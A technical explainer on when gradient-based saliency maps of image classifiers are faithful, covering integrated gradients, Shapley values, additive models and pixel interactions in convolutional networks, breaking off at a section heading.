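# When gradient maps of convolutional networks are faithful: pixel attribution and whole-image processing

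## What a gradient map of an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and computes one number for each class in a fixed list, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". A gradient map is a way of explaining one of those numbers by giving every pixel the derivative of the number with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the number would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers usually display the result as a picture the same size as the image and call it a saliency map.

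An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) observe in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that almost everyone in the field wants faithful explanations, but the word has no agreed definition. This vagueness matters for gradient maps because the same map can be an accurate answer to one question about a classifier and a badly wrong answer to another.

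### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one brightness value per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers.

Convolutional networks have been a standard tool for assigning such lists to classes since the work of LeCun and colleagues in 1989. According to Zeiler and Fergus in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), convolutional networks drew wide attention when one reached an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet 2012 benchmark, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second-placed entry had an error rate of 26.1%.

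The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. It usually adds a bias term, which is a learned constant. It repeats this calculation across the image with the same weights. Each sum goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grid by replacing each small block of values with a single value, such as the largest. The next layer's filters run over the output of this one, so a value several layers up depends on a wide area of the image.

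The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied gradient maps to large image classifiers. Its network had five convolutional layers with 64 to 256 filters each, a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, and an output of 1,000 class scores. It was trained on 1.2 million images.

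### Backpropagation to the pixels

Training adjusts the weights by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. Computing a gradient map uses the same procedure, but keeps the weights fixed and carries the derivatives one step further, to the pixels.

Each kind of layer has its own rule for passing derivatives backward. A convolutional layer passes them through the same weights it used in the forward pass, which amounts to a convolution with the filter flipped. A max-pooling layer sends the whole derivative to the input that had the largest value and nothing to the others. A ReLU passes the derivative on if its input was positive and otherwise blocks it. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, four ReLUs with inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10 receive derivatives of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 from above and pass down 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. One backward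 pass computes the derivatives for all pixels, so the method takes little compute.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) consider a network with one three-by-three filter, a ReLU at each position, and an output that sums the results. A pixel away from the border lies in nine patches. Its derivative is the sum of the weights applied to it in the patches whose ReLU is on. The pixel's brightness affects the derivative only by helping to determine which ReLUs are on. In an evenly lit area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At the edge of an object, the pattern changes, and so does the derivative. The gradient map of this network therefore resembles a drawing of the edges in the image, even when the weights are random.

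### The Taylor argument, and the picture made from it

Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier whose score is linear in the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written as a list, $w_c$ the list of weights for class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant. There, they argue, the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

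$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The list $w$ is the gradient map. The constant $b$ gets little attention in the argument, although it must equal $S_c(I_0) - w^\top I_0$ for the two sides to agree at $I_0$. It can be large, in which case most of the score comes from a term that doesn't belong to any pixel.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They expect these pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about trained networks that the Taylor expansion does not support. They tested it by using the maps to cut objects out of images and entering the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system, unlike theirs, had learned from location data.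 That is a respectable result for finding objects, but maps can find objects without describing the network's computation, since a network may base a score on the background.

To make the picture, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept only the largest of the three channels. They also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 for red, green and blue appears as 0.9, so the viewer cannot tell which colour matters or whether more of it would raise or lower the score. Any claim about how exact gradient maps are has to concern the signed derivatives, before this processing.

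The choice of the class score over the probability is deliberate too. In their companion method, which searches for an image that a network scores highly, Simonyan and colleagues found that a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. The same mixing affects the map. The derivative of the probability $P_c$ is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

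so it contains the derivatives of every class, and it shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1. A very confident classifier would get an almost blank map. (*Saliency Maps* speaks at one point of the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, but the formula it prints is for the class score.)

### Multiplying by the input, and averaging along a path

A derivative measures the rate at which a score changes with a pixel, but people often want to know how much of the score came from that pixel. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) calls the first sensitivity and the second attribution. It notes that even their units differ, since sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input and attribution in units of output. Its example is the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. At the point (0, 0), the derivatives are 1 and 0, so the output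 is sensitive only to $X_1$, but the output's value is 1 and all of it comes from $\cos(X_2)$.

The simplest way to get from a rate to an amount is gradient times input, the gradient map multiplied pixel by pixel with the image:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

where $f$ is the class score and $x$ the image. For colour images it is common to add the three products of a pixel, as Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, does, which keeps the sign that the absolute value destroys.

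Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly treats zero as the absence of a pixel's content. A reference image chosen explicitly for this purpose is called a baseline. It is often black, and the method compares the actual image with it. The colour that zero represents depends on how the images are preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from each image, so an input of zeros represented that average image, not a black one.

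A single derivative can also miss an amount entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-pixel network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, and gradient times input is zero as well, although the pixel has plainly raised the score from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$ and multiplies by the difference between the two:

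$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the difference, 2, gives the pixel an attribution of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

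These values always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a short proof in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the score at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all pixels of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the derivative of the score with respect to pixel $i$ at that point. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the integrated gradients, which must therefore equal $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$.

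### Three senses in which a map can be exact

Published work uses many overlapping names for the properties people want a pixel map to have. The three labels below are not standard terms, but they distinguish requirements that are easy to confuse. The symbol $s_i$ denotes the number a map gives to pixel $i$.

A map is *exact for small changes* if it correctly predicts how the score responds to a small change of any pixels. If $h$ is the list of changes, then

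$$f(x + h) = f(x) + \sum_i s_i h_i + e(h),$$

with an error $e(h)$ that shrinks faster than $h$ itself. The condition on the error is essential. Any continuous score changes little when the image changes little, so without it every map would pass. Potyka and colleagues call the property local quantitative faithfulness and prove that for a differentiable classifier the gradient is the only map that has it. A ReLU network is not differentiable at images where some unit's input is exactly zero. Away from those it does better than the definition asks: until a change is large enough to switch some unit on or off, or to alter which value wins in a pooling block, the network is a fixed linear function plus a constant, and the error is zero.

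A map is *exact in sum* if its numbers add up to the class score, or to the difference between that score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the rival method DeepLIFT, calls it summation-to-delta. The paper's earlier version, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), used essentially the same name. Sarpong and Commey list two more names, efficiency and local accuracy.

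A map is *exact for removal* if setting any group of pixels to the baseline lowers the score by the sum of their numbers. In symbols, for every group $G$,

$$f(x) - f(x_{G \to x'}) = \sum_{i \in G} s_i,$$

where $x_{G \to x'}$ is the image with the pixels in $G$ replaced by their baseline values. Covering parts of an image and watching the output is an old way of probing a network; Zeiler and Fergus did it in 2013, and Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counts 26 explanation methods that rest on some form of removal. Ancona and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), define a property called Sensitivity-n, which makes this demand for all groups of n pixels, with zero as the baseline. Exactness for removal is Sensitivity-n for every n.

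Exactness for removal is by far the hardest of these to satisfy, because it requires an equation for every group of pixels, and a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ groups. Exactness in sum is just the equation for the group containing the whole image, so a map that is exact for removal is also exact in sum. Exactness for small changes guarantees neither of the others. In the flat one-pixel network at $x = 2$, the derivative of 0 is correct for small changes and the integrated gradient of 1 is correct for the sum, but it is a mistake to read the 0 as meaning that the pixel did not matter.

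### The linear case

For a linear score the differences nearly disappear. Take an image of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and the score

$$f = 2a - b + 1.$$

At $a = 3$, $b = 1$ the score is 6, and the gradient map is (2, −1), as it is at every image. If $a$ rises by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.3, the map predicts a change of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the score falls to 5.9. The prediction is exact for changes of any size because the gradient is the same everywhere.

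Gradient times input is (6, −1), which adds up to 5. The missing 1 is the constant, which is also the score of the all-zero baseline. With the constant set aside, the numbers are exact in sum, and they are exact for removal too:

| Pixels set to zero | New score | Fall in score | Sum of their numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| $b$ | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The weights show how small changes to each pixel affect the score. The weights times the pixel values show how much each pixel contributes to the score and how much removing it would change the score. The two can rank the pixels differently. At $a = 0.1$, $b = 3$, the weights are still 2 and −1, so the score is more sensitive to $a$, but the products are 0.2 and −3, so removing $b$ changes the score more.

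Integrated gradients give nothing new here. For a general linear score $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$ the derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is $w_i$ at every point of the line from baseline to image, its average is again $w_i$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 w_i \, d\alpha = w_i (x_i - x_i').$$

With a zero baseline this is gradient times input. With the baseline (1, 1) in the example it is (4, 0), which adds up to the difference between the score of 6 and the baseline's score of 2. The posted text of Adebayo and colleagues gives half the correct value, $w/2$ instead of $w$, because of a stray factor $\alpha$ under the integral. With the zero baseline, the halved values would be 3 and −0.5, which add up to 2.5, while the score differs by 5. The error does not affect their argument that a linear model with random weights yields a noisy copy of the input, because halving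 every number leaves that picture unchanged.

Grabska-Barwińska illustrates the linear case with a classifier trained without a constant on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its gradient maps are the same ten pictures, one per digit class, for every input image, so they contain nothing about the particular image. Gradient times input does depend on the image, and its values for each class add up exactly to that class's score. Nearly all the stroke pixels of a handwritten 3 count in favour of class 3, and most of the stroke pixels of a handwritten 6 count against class 1. Black background pixels always get zero, however large their weights, because black is the baseline.

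Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves like a linear model, in which case the methods give the same attributions. Some nonlinear models also have an exact map. If a model adds up a separate curved function of each pixel, removing any set of pixels changes the output by the sum of their contributions, though the gradient at one image may not reveal those contributions. Interactions, where the effect of changing one pixel depends on the value of another, are a more serious obstacle, and convolutional networks have many of them. But as Grabska-Barwińska points out, the values of gradient times input still add up to the class score in a ReLU network without bias terms, which can be very far from linear. Sarpong and Commey's claim that gradient times input is complete only for linear models is therefore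 too strong.

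## Models that add up over pixels, and what the gradient tells about them

Linear scores are the simplest members of a larger family, in which each pixel makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. An additive model gives each pixel a curve where a linear model gives it a weight:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of pixels, and $f_i$ depends only on the brightness of pixel $i$. Each $f_i$ can rise and then fall, so a mid-grey pixel can add more to the model's output than either a black or a white one, which is impossible in a linear model.

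### One curve per variable

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed these models into the generalised additive model, the subject of their 1990 book. It has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where $y$ is the quantity to predict, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ its expected value, and $g$ the link function, which converts that expected value to a scale on which the effects add up. For a yes-or-no outcome the expected value is the probability $p$ of a yes, and the usual link is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The log-odds can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

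Statisticians regard such a model as readable because they can plot every curve. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Additive Models* that these plots describe exactly how the model computes its predictions. Anyone can look up the height of each curve at the input's value, add the heights and the constant, and get the model's score. The heights are slightly arbitrary, since adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues therefore shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero.

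Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, tested this readability on 50 people with some training in machine learning. In one part of the study, 24 of them saw either five curves or a decision tree, both describing the same network's predictions of bicycle rentals. Of those who saw the curves, 42% described the higher demand at rush hour and 33% found an error in the data. Of those who saw the tree, 0% and 8% did. The groups were small, and an additive model for colour photographs can need more than 150,000 curves. Such a model is still exact, but it has too many curves for anyone to read one by one.

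The link function determines which quantity adds up over pixels. Suppose two pixels each contribute 2 to a log-odds score that starts at 0, where the probability is 50%. Adding one pixel's contribution brings the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. Adding the other's brings the score to 4, but the probability only to 98%. Whichever pixel is added first raises the probability by 38 percentage points and the other raises it by 10, although the model treats them identically. A model that is additive in the score therefore has interactions in the probability. The same happens in a classifier with many classes, where softmax makes each probability depend on every class's score. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities stays additive, because it equals the difference between their scores.

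### Testing for additivity with mixed derivatives

*Function Trees* (2024) notes that if two pixels interact, the mixed derivative of the score, taken once with respect to each pixel, is nonzero somewhere. *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2023) states that a function splits into a sum if and only if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere.

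For images the argument is short. Each pixel can take any brightness between a lowest and a highest value, whatever the others are, so the possible images form a box. If a smooth score is additive, its derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is $f_i'(x_i)$, since all the other curves drop out, and differentiating again with respect to another pixel gives zero. Conversely, suppose that

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

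everywhere in the box. Then changing pixel $j$ never alters the derivative with respect to pixel $i$, which must be some function $g_i$ of $x_i$ alone. Now turn the baseline $x'$ into the image $x$ one pixel at a time. All the images on the way lie in the box, and the step for pixel $i$ changes the score by the same amount in whatever order the steps come. Adding up the steps gives

$$f(x) = f(x') + \sum_i \int_{x_i'}^{x_i} g_i(t)\, dt,$$

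which is an additive model.

So each pixel's entry in an additive model's gradient map depends only on that pixel. If two images agree at a pixel but their gradient maps differ there, the model is not additive.

ReLU networks need another version of the test. Such a network is linear within each of its linear regions, so its mixed derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the test above would declare every ReLU network additive. Take $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. Its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the line $a + b = 1$, where it does not exist. Yet brightening $a$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 if $b = 1$ and by nothing if $b = 0$. The remedy is to compare four actual scores:

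$$f(a, b) - f(a', b) - f(a, b') + f(a', b').$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $a' = b' = 0$, the example gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) divides this difference by the sizes of the two changes and shows that, for two features with two possible values each, the result is nonzero exactly when the model is not additive in the features. For a whole image, the model is additive exactly when the difference is zero for every pair of pixels, every choice of their values and every setting of the remaining pixels. The proof changes one pixel at a time, as before, and needs no derivatives.

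### Slopes and contributions

The gradient is exact for small changes in any differentiable model, but additivity does not make it exact in sum or for removal. In an additive model, a single gradient map gives the slope of each pixel's curve $f_i$ at the pixel's current brightness $x_i$. The pixel's contribution is the difference in the curve's height between the current brightness and the baseline $x_i'$, which is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i')$.

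Take the score

$$f = x_1^2 + 3x_2$$

at the image (3, 1), with zero as the baseline. The score is 12. The first curve climbs from 0 to 9 and the second from 0 to 3, so the contributions are (9, 3). They are exact for removal: setting the first pixel to zero leaves a score of 3, setting the second to zero leaves 9, and setting both to zero leaves 0.

The gradient at this image is (6, 3). If the first pixel goes from 3 to 3.1, the map predicts a rise of 0.6 in the score, close to the actual 0.61. But 6 is not the first pixel's share of the score. Gradient times input gives (18, 3), which adds up to 21, almost twice the actual score. The second pixel's value is correct because its curve is a straight line. The first pixel's value is twice what it should be because the multiplication uses the slope at 3 for the whole range from 0 to 3, but the curve starts out flat.

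For an additive model, gradient times input is correct at every image only if the model is linear. Let $h(t) = f_i(t) - f_i(0)$ be the true contribution of pixel $i$ at brightness $t$. Gradient times input gives $t\,h'(t)$, so it is correct at every brightness only if $t\,h'(t) = h(t)$ for all $t$. The derivative of $h(t)/t$, which is $(t\,h'(t) - h(t))/t^2$, is then zero, so $h(t)/t$ is constant and $h$ is a straight line. If $h(t) = t^p$, gradient times input is $p$ times the true contribution.

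### Where integrated gradients, removal and Shapley values agree

Integrated gradients get the contributions right. On the straight line from baseline to image, the derivative for pixel $i$ depends only on how far that pixel has moved, and therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 f_i'\bigl(x_i' + \alpha(x_i - x_i')\bigr)\, d\alpha = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i').$$

In the example, the slope of the first curve averages 3 between 0 and 3, so the curve contributes 3 times 3, or 9. The gradient fully determines an additive model's contributions, but computing them requires the gradients along the whole line.

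Removal leads to the same numbers. Conversely, if every image has a map that is exact for removal with respect to some fixed baseline, the model is additive. Subtracting the removal equation for all pixels except $i$ from the equation for all pixels shows that $s_i$ equals the score of the baseline image with only pixel $i$ restored, minus the score of the baseline. This difference depends on $x_i$ alone, so by the equation for all pixels, the score is a constant plus a sum of functions of one pixel each. So no method can produce maps that are exact for removal at every image if the model has interactions between pixels.

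Shapley values give the same contributions by a third route. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members. For an image, one starts from the baseline, restores the pixels one at a time in some order, and notes how much the score rises with each. A pixel's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

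where $v(S)$ is the score when only the pixels in $S$ have their actual values. Much of the appeal is a uniqueness theorem, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) recounts. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total and that a member who never changes the total gets nothing. In an additive model a pixel's rise is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i')$ in every order, so the averaging has no effect.

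The agreement no longer holds when pixels interact. The table compares the additive example with the product $x_1^2 x_2$, both at (3, 1) with a zero baseline.

| Score | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Fall when each pixel alone is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2 + 3x_2 = 12$ | (6, 3) | (18, 3) | (9, 3) | (9, 3) | (9, 3) |
| $x_1^2 x_2 = 9$ | (6, 9) | (18, 9) | (6, 3) | (4.5, 4.5) | (9, 9) |

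For the product, integrated gradients and Shapley values both add up to 9, but they divide it differently between the two pixels. Removing either pixel reduces the score from 9 to 0, so neither method gives the exact effect of removing each pixel.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the rule that produces the 4.5. Any function can be written as a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. An input's Shapley value is its own term plus half of each pair term it belongs to, a third of each triple term, and so on. We therefore can't tell from the values whether a model has interactions. An input that takes part in several interactions can even have a value of zero, if terms of opposite sign cancel.

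They also prove that Shapley values recover the curves of an additive model, but the conditions depend on how missing inputs are filled in. SHAP, the widely used version that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fills them in with values drawn from data and averages over the draws. If the draws do not depend on the inputs that are present, SHAP recovers each curve minus its average, which is the centred curve of Agarwal and colleagues. If the draws must be consistent with the inputs that are present, the proof requires statistically independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels are not independent. Suppose the score is $x_1$, and pixel 2 always has the same brightness as pixel 1. With consistent draws, knowing either pixel reveals the score, so each gets half the credit, although the model does not use pixel 2. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations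 (SHAP)*, the most common software packages use draws that do not depend on the other inputs.

To test this in practice, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on survey data and ran the standard SHAP software on it. For the input they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve. That curve was a step function, which is flat except at its jumps, so a gradient map would have been zero for nearly every data point.

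Later work has mostly concerned computation and correlated inputs. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes exact Shapley values, without sampling, for a model that is already a sum of terms. *Shapley Values* (2025) finds that one common sampling shortcut, based on paired orderings, recovers the additive parts of a model exactly, while the paired version of Kernel SHAP does not. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, extend the correspondence between Shapley values and additive models to correlated inputs and train additive models that produce Shapley values in a single forward pass.

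### Additive descriptions of networks that are not additive

Many explanation methods describe a network as a sum of one curve per input whether or not the network is one. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, measured how far such descriptions are from the network. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on five sets of tabular data and built the curves in four ways:

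- The gradient method averages gradient times input over the data and adds the score at zero.
- The Shapley method averages the Shapley values of the data points that share a value of the input.
- Partial dependence sets the input to a given value in every data point and averages the network's outputs.
- Distillation fits the curves directly to the network's outputs by least squares.

The table gives the typical (root mean square) difference between the sum of the curves and the network's output. Lower is better, and the units differ from row to row.

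| Data | Gradient | Shapley | Partial dependence | Distilled (trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Loan scores | 5.93 | 4.83 | 3.85 | 1.74 |
| Magic (a public benchmark) | 2.93 | 2.15 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| FICO credit scores | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Distillation has the lowest error throughout, as expected, because it minimises this error directly. On the loan data, additive curves with an error of 1.74 exist, so most of the gradient method's error of 5.93 could be avoided while still describing the network additively. The gradient method isn't always the worst, though, since it has a lower error than both Shapley values and partial dependence on the pneumonia data.

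The averaging accounts for much of the Shapley method's error. In the longer paper, Tan and colleagues report that Shapley values without averaging predict the actual bicycle rentals with an error of 0.37, against 1.02 for the averaged curves and 0.38 for the network itself. The unaveraged values come close to the network's error because, by definition, they add up to its output at each point.

Their synthetic experiments show two further difficulties. First, a network trained on an additive task does not necessarily become additive. On 50,000 examples generated from a sum of one-variable curves, an additive model had an error of 0.02, while the large network had an error of 0.14, which they attribute to the way its layers combine all the inputs. Second, additive descriptions can miss interactions. They added several to the data, including a term $x_1x_2$ with both inputs spread evenly between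 −1 and 1. This term averages to zero over either input, and it did not visibly appear in any of the additive descriptions.

### Neural additive models and pairwise terms

A network can also be built to be additive, rather than described that way after training. The neural additive models of Agarwal and colleagues use a separate small network to compute each input's curve, then add up the outputs. All the small networks are trained together. On tabular data, the restriction often makes little difference to performance. In predicting deaths in intensive care, their model scored 0.830 on a measure where higher is better, against 0.832 for an unrestricted network, and in detecting credit card fraud it scored 0.980 against 0.978. The gap was larger for Californian house prices, where its error was 0.562, against 0.492 for the unrestricted network and 0.728 for a linear model.

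Real data often contain sharp jumps, which ordinary ReLU units tend to smooth over, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit that learns steep slopes more easily. On the intensive-care data, models with the new units had much more jagged curves than models with standard units, but almost the same accuracy. This is a particular problem for gradient maps, because the slope of a jagged curve depends on exactly which small step the input is on, while the height changes much less from one step to the next.

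The obvious way to allow for interactions is to add a term for each pair of inputs, which can still be plotted as a heat map. These terms matter a great deal for predicting bicycle rentals, because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. Adding pairwise terms to distilled curves reduced Tan and colleagues' error from 0.98 to 0.60. Interactions also helped Enouen and Liu predict tree species. A model with one curve per input reached 72.4% accuracy, an additive model with a limited set of interactions reached 82.2%, and an unrestricted network reached 80.4%.

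For images the numbers get out of hand. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and pairs are not enough anyway. As Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, note, a model limited to pairwise terms cannot represent $x_1x_2x_3$. Their alternative is to apply the curves to weighted sums of the inputs. The product $x_1x_2$, for example, equals

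$$\tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

which is a sum of two curves. They prove that with enough weighted sums such a model can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But the terms now belong to mixtures of inputs, so the model no longer has a contribution for each pixel, and a pixel's derivative again depends on the other pixels.

### Why single pixels make poor terms

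A pixel doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a column in a table does. If a dog moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel on and around it changes, and an additive model has to score each new value without using the pixels next to it.

A small example shows that this can make two classes impossible for an additive model to separate. Each image is a ring of ten pixels, two of them white and the rest black. In class A the white pixels are neighbours, and in class B there is one black pixel between them. Each class has ten images, one for each position on the ring. Every pixel is white in exactly two images of each class, so an additive model's scores have the same total over the ten A images as over the ten B images. No choice of curves can therefore score all the A images above all the B images. A network with one convolutional filter can do so by adding each pixel to its right-hand neighbour,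 subtracting 1, applying a ReLU, and summing over the ring, which gives 1 for every A image and 0 for every B image.

Published accuracies for additive models over single pixels of natural photographs are hard to find, but Enouen and Liu tested a more flexible model on photographs of 200 bird species. Their model added up terms for whole patches of the image and reached 33.2% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network. *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) avoids the difficulty by using a convolutional network to compute a single term for the whole image, alongside the curves for ordinary variables, so the model is not additive within the image.

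Enouen and Liu take the gap in accuracy as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the convolutional network. They propose the comparison as a general check, and say that one can generally trust a network's Shapley values if an additive model matches the network's accuracy on the same data. A large gap does show that the network uses something an additive model lacks, but matching accuracy is weaker evidence that the Shapley values can be trusted. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by the most similar training cases, tended to be less accurate than an additive model but had very strong interactions. Enouen and Liu also mention fitting the additive model to the network's own predictions, as Tan and colleagues did. This is the better check because it compares the two functions directly.

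## Why convolutional networks do not add up over pixels

A convolutional network combines pixels in its first layer and combines the results again in every later layer. Pixels interact when the network adds several of them and then applies a nonlinear operation to the sum. Combining pixels is not enough on its own, since a linear model combines all of them without any interaction.

### Following pixels through the layers

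A single filter creates no interactions between pixels, because its output is a weighted sum of them. A stack of filters with no other operations between them is still linear.

A ReLU on its own does not create interactions between pixels. If each filter covered a single pixel of a grey image, each ReLU would compute a function of that pixel alone, and the sum of the outputs would be an additive model. But when a ReLU acts on a sum over several pixels, they all help determine whether it is on.

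In a row of four pixels with brightness (0, 0, 1, 1), the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour to give a difference z. Each unit outputs ReLU(z − 0.5), and the score is the sum of these outputs.

| Pixels under the filter | z | z − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| second and third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| third and fourth | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

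The score is 0.5. Only the middle unit is on, so the second pixel has a derivative of −1, the third has a derivative of 1, and the gradient map is (0, −1, 1, 0). The last pixel gets zero because the only unit that covers it is off. If that pixel's brightness rises from 1 to 3, the map predicts no change in the score, but the bottom unit's z rises to 2, its output rises from 0 to 1.5, and the score rises from 0.5 to 2. The prediction is correct until the last pixel reaches 1.5, after which the score rises as fast as the pixel does.

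The last pixel also interacts with the third. If the third pixel had a brightness of 3, raising the last one from 1 to 3 would leave the bottom unit off and the score unchanged.

Pooling by sums or averages is linear and adds no interactions. Max-pooling does add them, because a value affects the maximum only while it is the largest in its block. For two pixels,

$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a),$$

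so max-pooling amounts to another ReLU applied to a difference. The four scores with each pixel at 0 or 1 give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which would be zero in an additive model.

Depth determines how far apart two interacting pixels can be. With one layer of three-by-three filters, two pixels can interact only if some patch contains both, so each pixel interacts with at most the 24 others in the five-by-five block around it. In a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 600,000 of the 1.26 billion pairs of pixels can interact. A second such layer extends the block to nine by nine, and pooling makes it grow faster. Once a hidden unit depends on the whole image, as the units of a fully connected layer usually do, any two pixels can interact. A final layer that only takes a weighted sum adds no interactions.

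Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write out what these steps do to the gradient. For a network with one convolutional layer, ReLUs and a layer of output weights, the class score is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \sum_j v_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top y_j),$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $v_{ij}$ the output weight for that filter at that patch. One can build the gradient map by starting from an empty picture and, for every unit that is on, adding a copy of its filter, multiplied by $v_{ij}$, at the position of its patch. The image matters only through which units are on. With max-pooling, only the copies from units that won their block remain.

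The same construction works for the first layer of a deeper network, but there $v_{ij}$ is the derivative of the score with respect to that unit's output, so it varies with which units are on in the layers above. Changing a pixel in one corner can therefore change the score's derivative with respect to a pixel in the opposite corner, without affecting any first-layer unit that covers the second pixel.

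### Why a gradient map can look like a drawing of edges

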